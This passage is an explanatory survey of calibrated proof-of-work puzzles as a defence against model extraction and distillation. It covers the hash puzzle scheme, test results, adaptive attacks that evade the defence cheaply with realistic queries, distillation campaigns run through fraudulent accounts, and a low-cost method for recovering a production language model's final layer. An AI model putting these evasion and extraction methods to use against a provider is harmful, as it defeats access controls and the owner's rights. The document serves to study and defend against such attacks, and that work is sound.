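# Computational cost barriers against model extraction by well-funded attackers

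## What model extraction and proof-of-work puzzles are

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model, or of some of its abilities, from its answers to queries. It threatens companies that keep a model on their own servers and sell access through an online interface (an API), where customers see the model's outputs but not its parameters, the numbers set by training. Proof of work is easily checked evidence that someone has done a certain amount of computation. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) proposed using it against model extraction by having the provider hold back each answer until the user has solved a computational puzzle. The work is meant to be barely noticeable to a customer who wants a few answers, while someone who collects answers in bulk to train a copy would have to do it thousands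 or millions of times. Unlike earlier defences that distort or shorten answers, this one leaves them intact.

### Copying a model from its answers

The attacker chooses some inputs, sends them to the victim model and records the outputs. The attacker then trains a substitute model on the recorded pairs until it gives roughly the victim's output for each input. The attacker doesn't need the victim's parameters or training data. Extraction costs less than training a model from scratch because, as Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot explain in a blog post, the outputs carry information that the victim extracted from its training set, and this information is easier to learn from the outputs than from raw data.

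An attacker can copy a very simple model by solving equations instead of training. A logistic regression multiplies each of *d* input features by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the sum into a probability *p*. Since log(*p*/(1−*p*)) equals that sum, each query that returns a probability gives one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, and *d* + 1 queries are normally enough to solve for them. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this method to copy a digit-recognition model on Amazon's machine-learning service with 650 queries in 70 seconds. They used a different method to copy a decision tree on another service, BigML, with 4,013 queries. Both copies agreed with the originals, which the researchers had trained in their own accounts, on every input tested. When they assumed an interface that returned only the predicted category,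 without a probability, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

Large neural networks have far too many parameters for this kind of algebra, so attackers train their copies instead, and the number of answers they need depends heavily on the data they already have. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) attacked a classifier of house-number photographs that was right 97.36% of the time. With 250 of its answers and ordinary training, their copy reached 79.25%. A training method that also learns from unlabelled pictures raised this to 95.82% with the same 250 answers, but the attacker held all 73,257 of the victim's training images and lacked only the labels. An attacker with no in-distribution data (inputs of the kind the model was built for) needs far more queries. For the same photographs, Dziedzic and colleagues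 list an attack that uses two million queries, all with synthetic inputs.

### Accuracy, exact behaviour, or one ability

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two goals an attacker may have when copying a model. An attacker who wants *accuracy* tries to maximise the probability that the copy gives the correct answer on inputs typical of the task. An attacker who wants *fidelity* tries to maximise the probability that the copy gives the same answer as the victim, errors included. Perfect fidelity on every possible input is called functional equivalence. An attacker who means to use or sell the copy will usually settle for accuracy, the easiest of these goals, since the victim's mistakes are of no use to him. A spammer who wants to test messages on a copy of someone's spam filter needs fidelity, because he is looking for the filter's mistakes.

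Training alone does not let an attacker copy a model's behaviour exactly. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a clothing-image classifier on the same set of its answers, varying only the random choices made in training. The copies agreed with the original on about 93.4% of test images. Matching the original's random choices raised agreement only to 93.7%, and the hardware caused the remaining difference. To do better, the researchers had to recover the weights directly. Their method worked on networks with a single hidden layer whose raw outputs they could read to 64-bit precision, conditions far from those of commercial language models.

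Often the attacker wants to copy only one of the victim model's abilities, such as writing software. This is the usual aim with large language models, and the usual method is distillation, or training one model on another model's outputs. Google describes the typical procedure as giving a stronger "teacher" model problems from a particular domain, then fine-tuning a "student" model (continuing its training) on the answers. Distillation itself is legitimate. AI companies distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and Google sells distillation as a service. It becomes model extraction when the teacher's owner has not given permission. Writers on the subject, including Lawfare, use "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" for the same thing.

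The largest public accusations concern this third goal. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By this account, MiniMax collected over 13 million of them and concentrated on agentic coding (where the model programs by itself) and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it also cites them in support of export controls that it favours. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against the same laboratories and three more companies. Some of the abilities they list as targets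 are quite narrow, such as legal work and customer-service dialogue.

A controlled experiment shows how far apart the goals can lie for language models. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, ran six extraction methods with 1,000 queries each, using a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as teacher and one with 8 billion as student. One method trained the student on the teacher's full responses. Another, Model Leeching, cut each response down to the bare answer first. The two students scored almost the same on a set of six standard tests, 61.10% and 61.05%. But on a measure of how closely their text resembled the teacher's, where identical text scores 1, the first student got 0.337 and the second 0.073. So a student can do as well on the tests while writing nothing like its teacher. (The 8-billion-parameter model was already a finished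 assistant before the first query, so the test scores do not tell us how much of its skill came from the teacher.)

### The hash puzzle

The puzzle in the scheme of Dziedzic and colleagues relies on a hash function, a procedure that turns any string of characters into a string of bits of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, but the output looks random, and a change of one character in the input scrambles it completely. Nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a desired output, so a person who wants a hash of a particular form has to keep trying inputs. The exchange runs as follows:

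1. The user sends a query. The server replies with a challenge string and a difficulty *k*.
2. The user's computer adds a suffix to the challenge, hashes the result and looks at the first *k* bits. If any of them is a 1, it tries another suffix.
3. Once a hash begins with *k* zeros, the computer sends the successful suffix to the server.
4. The server hashes the challenge and suffix once, checks the zeros, and releases the model's answer.

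Each bit of a hash is as likely to be 0 as 1, so a single attempt produces *k* leading zeros with probability 1/2^*k*, the same chance as tossing *k* heads in a row. The number of attempts needed to succeed follows a geometric distribution with mean 2^*k*.

At *k* = 20, a solution takes 1,048,576 attempts on average, and at *k* = 21 it takes 2,097,152. A computer that computes a million hashes a second would need about 1.05 seconds for the first puzzle and 2.1 seconds for the second. The server checks either solution with one hash, so a provider can double the user's work by requiring one more zero without adding to its own checking work.

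Dziedzic and colleagues count zeros in bits to get this fine control. The original software for this type of puzzle counted hexadecimal digits, each worth four bits, so each additional zero digit multiplied the work by 16. Solving usually took less than a second with five zero digits, and as long as 511 seconds with seven. Steps of that size would be too coarse for their calibrated version, which raises the difficulty according to how much a user's queries are estimated to reveal about the model.

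The number of attempts a puzzle takes varies widely around the average. The variance is 2^*k*(2^*k* − 1), so the standard deviation is almost exactly 2^*k*, as large as the mean. For any reasonably large *k*, the chance that a puzzle takes more than *t* times the average is close to e^−*t*. At *k* = 20, half of all puzzles are solved within about 727,000 attempts, but one in twenty takes more than 3.1 million. Past failures don't reduce the expected number of remaining attempts, so a computer that has failed a million times can still expect to need about another million. A customer whose puzzles take a second on average will sometimes finish almost immediately and sometimes wait three seconds or longer.

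Luck averages out over many puzzles. If an attacker needs *N* answers at a constant difficulty, the total work has a mean of *N* × 2^*k* attempts and a standard deviation of √*N* × 2^*k*. The standard deviation is therefore 1/√*N* of the mean, or 1% for 10,000 puzzles. This lets the attacker predict the total work quite accurately before starting, which an ordinary customer cannot do for a single answer.

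The challenge comes from the server because, if users could choose their own starting strings, an attacker could solve puzzles in advance and save the solutions. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) gives the example of someone who spends a year computing solutions that are all valid on the same day, then uses them to overwhelm the system. A fresh, unpredictable challenge for each query prevents this and also lets the server set a different difficulty for each user. The provider has no secret key to guard, because this puzzle has no shortcut, even for the party that sets it.

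### From junk mail to models

Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed the idea behind proof-of-work puzzles in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*. They wanted the sender of each message to compute a "moderately hard, but not intractable" function, which would require little computation from a private correspondent but a great deal from a bulk mailer. Their candidate functions came from number theory. One was finding a square root modulo a large prime, which takes many multiplications to compute but only one to check. Back proposed Hashcash in May 1997, also to combat e-mail abuse and without knowing of the earlier work. His 2002 paper describes the puzzle with leading zeros, which Bitcoin later adopted for mining. Proof-of-work was less successful against spam. In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) calculated that puzzles hard enough to discourage spammers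 would also obstruct many legitimate senders.

Dwork and Naor offered their method for cases where the owner of a resource wishes to "restrain, but not prohibit" its use. A company whose rival is copying its model wants more than restraint. Suppose the rival needs 16 million answers, the number in Anthropic's accusation, and each one carries a puzzle with *k* = 20. Solving them all would take about 17 trillion hash attempts, or 194 days for a single computer at a million attempts a second. That might put off a hobbyist. But a laboratory that trains AI models has many computers and the money to rent more, so it is unclear whether the puzzles would stop the laboratory or only make the copy slower and more expensive to obtain.

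## How calibrated proof of work charges for each answer, and what its tests showed

A puzzle of fixed difficulty demands as much computation per answer from a customer as from a company copying the model, so the provider can make copying harder only by increasing the work for everyone. The calibrated version tries to avoid this by setting the difficulty *k* separately for each user. Dziedzic and colleagues estimate how much a user's queries have revealed about the model so far, compare that with what an ordinary customer would have revealed by the same point, and raise *k* as the gap grows. The scheme depends on this estimate, because if it confuses copiers with customers, the hard puzzles go to ordinary customers or to nobody.

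### Measuring what an answer reveals

Calibration adds a stage between the user's query and the puzzle. A leakage estimator calculates the privacy leakage from answering each batch of queries and passes it to a puzzle server. The server adds this to the user's running total and generates a puzzle whose difficulty depends on that total. The rest of the exchange is the same as with a fixed puzzle, and the model processes the queries only after the server has checked the solution.

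The estimator uses PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). PATE comes from differential privacy, the study of how to publish results computed from a data set without revealing much about any single record. The provider splits its training data into separate parts and trains one "teacher" model on each. For every query, each teacher votes for a class. Any one training record can influence only one teacher, so when nearly all the votes agree, no single record can have affected the result much, and the answer reveals little about the training data. When the votes are split, the result may depend on a few teachers, and the answer reveals more about the data that trained them.

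To put a number on this, PATE adds random noise to each vote count and works out how likely the noise is to change the winner. If *n*ᵢ teachers vote for class *i*, the leading class is *i*\*, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the paper gives this probability as

½ Σ_{i≠i\*} erfc( (*n*_{i\*} − *n*ᵢ) / 2σ )

The complementary error function, erfc, equals 1 at zero and falls rapidly towards 0 as its argument grows. Dziedzic and colleagues used 250 teachers and σ = 10 for handwritten digits. With these settings, if 240 teachers vote for "7" and 10 for "1", the lead is 230 votes and the probability is practically zero. If the vote is 130 to 120, the lead is only 10 and the probability is ½ erfc(0.5), or about 0.24. Standard rules of differential privacy convert the pattern of votes into a privacy loss. The losses from successive answers add up, so the provider needs to store only one number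 per user.

The teachers serve only as a meter. The answer itself still comes from the original model.

PATE was built to measure what an answer reveals about training records, whereas a provider worried about copying wants to know how much the answer helps someone train a substitute. The two overlap because teachers tend to disagree about inputs near the boundary between two classes, and a copier wants to know where the boundaries are. But teachers also disagree about inputs that are merely unusual. Models trained only on digits will split their votes on a photograph of a dog, whether or not the resulting label is useful to a copier.

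The meter also adds to the provider's computation. For a batch of 64 house-number pictures, the model alone took 0.25 seconds and the model with PATE took 2.17, nearly nine times as long. Adding PATE made the model take about four times as long on small colour photographs and about twice as long on digits. The provider does this extra work before the user has solved anything. Dziedzic and colleagues also tried using the entropy (roughly, the uncertainty) of the model's own output as the meter, which added no noticeable time. They preferred PATE for security, because an attacker who sees the output probabilities can calculate their entropy but needs the whole training set to calculate the PATE cost.

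### From leakage to zero bits

The provider next needs to know what a normal total looks like. Dziedzic and colleagues define the ordinary user as someone who sends in-distribution data in random order. From records of such users they fit a straight line that predicts the total privacy cost from the number of queries. Whenever a batch arrives, the server takes the absolute difference *x* between the user's actual total and the predicted one, and converts it into a solving time with a function such as

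*f*(*x*) = *a*^*x*

The model's owner chooses *a*. The tests used 1.0075, which kept the ordinary user's total time below twice the original while requiring as much work as possible from attackers. Since 1.0075^93 is about 2, the function's value doubles with every additional 93 units of difference.

A second fitted line converts the desired time into a number of zero bits, *k*. Each additional bit doubles the solving time, so the logarithm of the time rises linearly with *k*, and the provider can time a few puzzles and estimate the rest from the line. These estimates apply to the machine the provider used for timing, and an attacker may own far faster ones.

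Because *x* is an absolute difference, a customer whose queries reveal less than expected also gets harder puzzles. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest replacing the single line with an upper and a lower bound if ordinary users vary a lot.

More seriously, the baseline rises with the number of queries. The server compares a user who has sent ten million queries with a hypothetical ordinary user who has also sent ten million, so volume alone does not increase the work required for each answer. The method does not simply count queries because a count would not have distinguished attackers from ordinary users in the experiments, where an attacker sending unrelated photographs could train as good a copy as an ordinary user could from the same number of answers. But an attacker whose queries look ordinary does only the ordinary amount of work for each answer, however many he collects.

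### The tests of 2022

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the scheme on four image classifiers. The victim models recognised handwritten digits (the MNIST data set, 99.4% accuracy), clothing (FashionMNIST, 92.2%), house numbers (SVHN, 96.2%) and small colour photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR10, 95.6%). By the paper's count they ran eight attacks, which differ mainly in where the attacker gets his inputs:

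- MixMatch and the "active learning" attacks use in-distribution pictures.
- The Jacobian attacks begin with 150 such pictures and alter them to make more.
- Knockoff and CopyCat send real photographs of unrelated things.
- DataFree has no pictures at all and trains a second network to invent them.

The table gives the most informative rows from Dziedzic and colleagues' results. "Accuracy" is the accuracy of a copy trained on the answers. The rows for ordinary users also list an accuracy, since anyone, including the user, can train a model on the answers a user receives.

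| Victim | Who is asking | Inputs | Answers | Seconds without puzzles | Seconds with puzzles | Accuracy of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary user | in-distribution | 10,000 | 73.6 | 83.9 | 98.4% |
| MNIST | Knockoff | unrelated photographs | 10,000 | 73.6 | 21,283 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | in-distribution | 8,000 | 277.8 | 286.3 | 97.2% |
| SVHN | Ordinary user | in-distribution | 24,000 | 833.3 | 859.4 | 95.6% |
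| SVHN | Knockoff | unrelated photographs | 24,000 | 833.3 | 33,413 | 92.5% |
| CIFAR10 | MixMatch | in-distribution | 8,000 | 131.8 | 163.0 | 91.7% |
| CIFAR10 | Ordinary user | in-distribution | 9,000 | 148.3 | 182.4 | 65.7% |
| CIFAR10 | Knockoff | photographs from a related set | 30,000 | 494.4 | 86,185 | 87.8% |
| CIFAR10 | DataFree | synthetic | 20 million | 322,000 | 2,950,000 | 87.2% |

The puzzles add a long delay for the attackers they were designed to deter. Knockoff's 30,000 queries to the CIFAR10 model take a little over eight minutes without puzzles and almost 24 hours with them, 174 times as long. An ordinary user of the digit model waits 14% longer. DataFree has the worst inputs, but the puzzles multiply its time by a smaller factor, between 5 and 19 depending on the data set. It still takes the longest because it needs millions of answers.

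Proof of work raises the MixMatch attack's time on CIFAR10 from 131.8 to 163 seconds, an increase of 24%, compared with 23% for the ordinary user. The attack produces a copy with 91.7% accuracy, the best of any attack on that model. The scheme slows MixMatch little more than an ordinary user because their queries have nearly the same privacy cost. Dividing each total by the number of queries gives 2.80 per query for MixMatch and 2.79 for the ordinary user on CIFAR10, and the figures for the other two data sets in the table also agree to within 1%. This similarity is expected, because MixMatch picks its queries at random from in-distribution pictures, which is how Dziedzic and colleagues define an ordinary user. The sophisticated part of the attack is the training, which happens after the queries.

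The results for ordinary users are just as problematic for the defense. On SVHN, answers to 24,000 ordinary queries are enough to train a copy with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 96.2% for the victim model, and the puzzles add a total of 26 seconds.

Some of the added times must have been calculated, since they are too long to have been measured. The largest is in the paper's appendix, where DataFree needs 2.29 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 7,000 years, to copy the CIFAR10 model. The authors note that their fitted lines extend to arbitrarily large costs and times. In the main results the same attack takes 2.95 million seconds, or 34 days, nearly 80,000 times less. The appendix table uses a different version of the meter, which replaces the teachers' votes with the labels of the nearest training pictures. A figure such as "100 times" therefore depends on the choice of meter and of *a*, and a provider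 could have made it almost anything. The times for MixMatch and for the ordinary user differ little between the two tables in relative terms, because both stay close to the baseline.

### Attackers with realistic data

The extra work falls on people who lack realistic inputs. An attacker who finds the puzzles for strange queries too expensive can send ordinary-looking queries instead and solve only the ordinary puzzles, so calibration never costs him more than a supply of realistic data would.

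Dziedzic and colleagues say that in-distribution samples "might not be feasible to collect" for an attacker. *Model Extraction*, a set of slides by one of the co-authors, rates the upfront cost of MixMatch "High" and that of Knockoff "Low". This is a fair point for a student with a laptop, and it may be for almost anyone if the target model reads medical scans. But the tests needed few pictures. MixMatch used 8,000 labelled pictures and 8,000 unlabelled ones. In an appendix run on house numbers, it reached 90.8% with 250 answers, for which the puzzles raised the time from 2.19 to 2.64 seconds. A company that can pay photographers or buy a data set can usually get that many pictures of house numbers.

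For language models, realistic data means prompts that people actually send. A rival that runs its own assistant has these in its logs. Resellers are another possible source. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank that advocates stronger measures against copying by Chinese companies, describes "transfer stations" that sell many customers unauthorised access to American models. Some of these can read the prompts they forward. If a reseller kept and sold this traffic, the buyer would get real prompts with the model's answers, and the reseller would already have solved any puzzles while serving its paying customers.

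Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, are less sure that attackers can get data easily. They give an attacker two separate budgets, one for the number of queries and one for the number of distinct prompts. They argue that prompts for drawing out a particular ability are costly to write at scale and that an attacker can't get more on demand. That seems right for specialised skills, although an attacker can have the victim model write some of the prompts. Anthropic lists generating tens of thousands of unique training tasks among the purposes of the campaigns it describes. If prompts are scarce, hash puzzles are an indirect way to exploit that scarcity, because an attacker's well-made prompt about software looks like an ordinary one and would get a puzzle of ordinary difficulty.

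The framework of Libon and colleagues also treats everything the attacker computes on his own machines as free, because local computation depends on the attacker's resources and not on the provider's rules. Solving puzzles is local computation, so under this assumption it adds nothing to the attacker's costs. That understates the cost of puzzles in general, since hashing uses electricity and hardware, but it may be close to accurate for a laboratory that already trains large models.

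### Attackers who know about the scheme

Dziedzic and colleagues also designed attacks against their own defence. In EntropyRev, the attacker sends the queries for which the unfinished copy's predictions are most certain, hoping that the victim's system will also assign them a low privacy cost. WorstCase assumes that the attacker knows the exact privacy cost of every possible query and sends those with the lowest. Neither attack gains much with in-distribution images, because they all have about the same privacy cost. They conclude that the attacker "cannot game our system". The attacker also has little reason to try, because in-distribution queries already require only the ordinary amount of work.

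The trials that start from unrelated photographs are more informative, because those queries normally require much more extra work, which an attacker can try to avoid. The authors argue that adaptive attackers face a tradeoff, since the queries that require the least work also reveal the least about the model. The CIFAR10 results support this. By picking queries that require little work, WorstCase cuts the time from 290,377 seconds to 139,208, but the copy's accuracy falls from 87.8% to 70.5%. On the digit model, it saves about two fifths of the time and loses 3.4 points of accuracy.

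The reply fails on house numbers. With puzzles, Knockoff's 25,000 queries take 247,506 seconds, or nearly three days. WorstCase sends the same number of queries from the same collection of photographs and takes 254.1 seconds, slightly less than an ordinary user's 257.4. Its copy is right 88.3% of the time, compared with 92.5% for Knockoff's. An attacker can therefore cut the time roughly a thousandfold by giving up about four points of accuracy. This result is in the appendix, and the main text does not discuss it.

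WorstCase is an idealised attacker, whereas a real one must guess the costs, and EntropyRev's results show that this is hard. EntropyRev cut the attack time by only 9% on house numbers and not at all on CIFAR10, and on the digit model it took longer than Knockoff (58,078 seconds against 42,513). Dziedzic and colleagues add that if the provider returns probabilities, an attacker could use them to estimate a query's cost, but they arrive with the answer, too late to help choose what to send.

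The user learns the puzzle's difficulty, *k*, which reflects the batch's cost, before doing any work. An attacker could therefore send a batch, look at *k*, and abandon the puzzle if it is too hard. But the server would already have added the batch's cost to the attacker's total, so each account would soon stop being useful and the attacker would need many of them. Nobody seems to have tested this attack.

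A third adaptive attack, InOut, mixes a few in-distribution pictures into a stream of unrelated ones to limit the total privacy cost. It had a lower privacy cost and produced a more accurate copy than CopyCat, which sends only unrelated photographs. It still did considerably worse than an attacker using only in-distribution pictures, so even a small amount of realistic data helps an attacker, and the benefit grows with the amount.

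### A theoretical limit on watching queries

A better way of measuring queries might catch extraction that PATE misses. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) studied how far any such improvement could go. It defines an observational defence as one that tries to detect extraction by analysing the distribution of a client's queries. A provider wants this defence to be both *complete*, meaning that benign clients can use the model freely, and *sound*, meaning that it catches adversarial clients and stops them from reverse-engineering the model.

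Karchmer proved that an efficient observational defence that meets a basic form of completeness cannot be sound for models that a decision tree of polynomial size can compute. The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption called subexponential Learning Parity with Noise. In the problem it concerns, someone holds a secret string of bits and publishes many random strings. Beside each one, they note whether it has an odd or even number of 1s in the positions where the secret has a 1, but a fraction of the notes are wrong. The assumption is that recovering the secret from the strings and notes is infeasible, even for algorithms with a good deal more than polynomial time.

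The proof constructs an attack, based on Canetti and Karchmer's earlier work on "covert learning", that gets past every defence of this type. The attacker doesn't need to know how the defence works or adjust queries in response to earlier answers.

The theorem is about detecting attackers, but it also bears on calibrated proof of work, which only makes them do more computation. Suppose a server could use the queries to set a puzzle difficulty that was reliably higher for these attackers than for benign clients. The difficulty would then serve as a detector, and the provider could cut off anyone above a certain level. So a scheme that sets difficulty from the queries faces the same obstacle as one that bans clients on the same evidence, at least for the models the theorem covers. The theorem does not cover neural networks in general or estimate how many queries or dollars a practical attack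 would take. It does show that a reliable way to give attackers harder puzzles need not exist. For the image classifiers of 2022, the cryptographic argument is hardly needed, because MixMatch got past the defense by choosing images at random.

### Language models and later work

The 2022 results are dated. The digit classifier had 431,080 parameters and returned one of ten labels. No published work seems to have tested the scheme on a language model. *Let Them Steal* (2026), which proposes a different defence for language models, mentions it among earlier approaches. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compares defences on modern language models, but only those that work on the model's output.

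Within months of the original paper, *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) described why calibrated proof of work is hard to apply to encoders, models that turn an input into a list of numbers for other programs to use. An encoder learns from very large and varied data and serves tasks that its owner can't foresee, so in principle any query might be legitimate, and there is no obvious ordinary user to compare each user with. An encoder also doesn't choose among classes, so PATE has no votes to count. The provider could calculate the entropy of the input picture, but that doesn't depend on the model, so it doesn't show what the model leaks.

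Chat models have both problems, because their customers send anything from tax questions to source code and the answers are long texts. A provider could perhaps collect votes on each successive word, but it would have to run dozens of separately trained language models on every query, and this metering might cost more than generating the answer.

Evidence from real campaigns also suggests that a meter for single queries would miss the main signs of extraction. Anthropic gives an example of a typical distillation prompt, an instruction to act as an expert data analyst, and says it may seem benign on its own. The campaign became apparent from tens of thousands of variations on that prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all aimed at the same narrow ability. The calibrated scheme discards much of this signal because it subtracts the number of queries before it sets the amount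 of work. CNAS adds that resellers mix distillation with so much ordinary coding, translation and drafting that the provider cannot reliably distinguish the combined traffic from normal use by its behaviour. The provider can still see the text of the prompts, so a meter might be able to detect repeated structure across accounts, but it would have to work very differently from PATE.

In the later paper *Proof of Spacetime as a Defensive Technique Against Model Extraction Attacks*, Fukuda (2023) objected that an attacker can meet proof of work by adding computing power, and proposed making users store the result of a calculation as well as perform it. In Fukuda's simulations, this took attackers 1.07 times as long as proof of work did, and ordinary users 0.64 times as long. The gap between the two groups widened mostly because ordinary users waited less.

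*MISLEADER* (2025) drops the assumption that attackers send unusual inputs. It argues that a provider sees only queries and answers, and cannot know what data an attacker holds or how they will train on it. The defence therefore has to work against realistic queries too. It tries to do this by answering from a group of distilled models that stay accurate for customers but are hard to learn from.

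In August 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a test on language models with in-distribution queries in *Caliber*. Their method requires additional queries from the attacker instead of hashes. It adds random noise to the scores returned to suspicious accounts, so anyone who wants clean scores must repeat each query and average the results. The victim was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions, and the attacker had 12,042 questions of the same kind. Without the defence, training on the victim's scores raised the accuracy of three smaller models by 7.0, 3.1 and 3.6 percentage points. With enough noise to cut the victim's own accuracy to about three quarters of its normal level, the smallest model still gained 2.3 points, while the other two lost 0.4 and 1.3.

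Wang and colleagues also measured how many answers an attacker needs to undo the noise on an image classifier. Asking about each picture 16 times raised the copy from 50.0% to 60.4%, almost the 60.5% it reached with no defence. When they added the same noise each time a picture was repeated, repetition no longer helped and the copy reached only 50.3%, though they expect a determined attacker to get round this by sending slight variations of each picture.

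Unlike the extra computation in calibrated proof of work, this multiplier also applies to an attacker with realistic data. But it applies only to accounts the provider has flagged, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a provider cannot reliably separate extraction from heavy legitimate use. They call their method "a cost-amplification mechanism, not a denial one".

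## What a copy is worth, how many answers it takes and what attackers can spend

Raising the cost of copying a model prevents a copy only if it changes the attacker's decision. The provider therefore has to compare that cost with what a particular attacker can pay, what they would gain and how long they can wait.

### Three tests

Let *N* be the number of answers the attacker needs, *p* the price of an answer, and *w* the puzzle cost, meaning what it costs the attacker to solve one puzzle on his own hardware. Let *F* stand for the fixed costs, such as setting up accounts, obtaining inputs and training the copy. The whole attack then costs

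*C* = *F* + *N* × (*p* + *w*)

The provider can put three questions about any attacker:

1. Affordability: is *C* greater than *B*, the most he is able to spend?
2. Profitability: is *C* greater than *V*, the value of the copy to him?
3. Patience: does collecting the answers take longer than *L*, the time for which the copied abilities stay worth having?

A yes on any one test is enough to deter the attacker. A student with $500 cannot pay $1,000 for 100,000 answers at a cent each, whatever the copy is worth. A company could easily pay that, but it has no reason to if an equally good model costs $800 elsewhere. Neither wants a copy that will be obsolete before it is finished.

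An attacker whom a puzzle "merely delays" has passed the first two tests, because he can pay and the copy is worth the money. The delay deters him only if it lasts beyond *L*. A shorter delay still makes the copy less valuable to him, because less of its useful life is left when he gets it. If a copy earns its value evenly over six months, a two-month delay removes a third of *V*, which may make the attack unprofitable.

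The first two tests also give the puzzle cost at which an attack stops making sense. If *M* is the smaller of *B* and *V*, the threshold is

*w*\* = (*M* − *F*)/*N* − *p*

When *w*\* is negative, the ordinary price already deters the attacker and the puzzles are unnecessary. Otherwise the threshold depends heavily on *N*, because an attacker who needs a thousandth as many answers can afford to spend roughly a thousand times as much on each one.

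### Why the alternatives limit a copy's value

The value of a copy, *V*, can't exceed the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same abilities. That might be training from scratch, buying labelled data, or starting from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. If a company could train an equivalent model for $50 million, a copy saves it at most $50 million, even if it expects to earn $1 billion from the model.

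For a small classifier this limit can be very low. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) priced the labels for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs also used in the tests of calibrated proof of work. Amazon's labelling service charged 4 cents a picture, or $2,400 for all 60,000, and anyone could collect the pictures free from the internet. An attacker with only synthetic inputs needs about 20 million answers, so he breaks even at $0.00012 an answer, and almost any price would deter him even without a proof-of-work puzzle.

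Three thousand answers are too few to train an equivalent model, so the same calculation overstates what an attacker with 3,000 real pictures could pay when it gives 80 cents an answer. In the same paper's experiments, a copy trained on a tenth of the victim's training pictures was right 79.21% of the time, against 95.54% for the victim. A copy trained on half the pictures, about 25,000, was right 92.09% of the time, and at that number of answers the break-even price is about 10 cents each.

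The attacker could also send his pictures to Amazon for labelling instead of querying the victim. Shafran and colleagues trained copies on the victim's full probabilities, on its bare labels and on the true labels, and found nearly the same accuracy each time. The copies also learned no faster from the victim than from the true labels. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the victim is a "labeling oracle" to such an attacker, worth no more than another labeller. At Amazon's price, he should switch as soon as *p* + *w* exceeds 4 cents, however many answers he needs. This deters the extraction, but the attacker still gets an equally good classifier. Labels that require a doctor cost much more, and Shafran and colleagues accept that querying a medical model may be the cheapest way to get them.

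The comparison is harder for a language model, whose answers may contain pages of reasoning or working code. Human experts charge far more than 4 cents for such answers. An open-weight model can produce them cheaply, but an attacker who wants abilities that no open-weight model has yet must pay experts, train for those abilities independently or copy them. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, describes copying as a shortcut to more computing power. Because the supply of chips is limited, some laboratories have more money than they can spend on them, and buying answers lets them use somebody else's chips. For these laboratories, the published cost of a training run understates *V*, since they can't buy the necessary chips at that price.

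*V* is the value of what the attacker gets, which is usually less than the whole model. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing. It can preserve selected skills in a smaller system that costs less to run.

### How many answers a classifier takes

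For a classifier, *N* depends mostly on the inputs the attacker already has. It ranges from the 250 answers Jagielski and colleagues used to the millions that attacks with synthetic inputs take. Shafran and colleagues found the same dependence when they kept the number of queries constant and varied the share of real training data. Adding other queries improved the copy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the victim's data, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of it.

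They also built a version of the victim model that gave plausible but false answers to unusual inputs. Attackers with little real data then did much worse, sometimes worse than if they had sent no extra queries. Unrelated queries had helped them only because the original model's answers happened to reveal something about the task. Random inputs are almost never a useful substitute for real data. Shafran and colleagues estimate that the chance of a random input being the relevant kind is 0.00001% for CIFAR10 and 0.01% for a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

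They therefore argue that the threat from model extraction is often exaggerated, because the attacker bears costs comparable to the victim's. Acquiring the data may cost more than acquiring the labels, and a puzzle raises only the price of labels. If an attacker pays $10 for each medical scan he sends, a one-cent puzzle adds 0.1% to his cost per example. The argument comes from classifiers and fits language models less well, because an attacker can have a model write many of the prompts. It still holds wherever good prompts are expensive.

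### Part of a production model for under $20

Millions of queries can cost little. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of two OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. Their attack exploited a linear-algebra property that holds for most models of this type.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In its last step, it multiplies an internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the same *h* columns of the matrix. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but *h* is only a few thousand, so an attacker who collects more than *h* lists will find that the later ones are combinations of the earlier ones. Counting the independent lists gives *h*, and a standard decomposition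 of the lists gives the matrix, apart from an unknown *h* × *h* factor.

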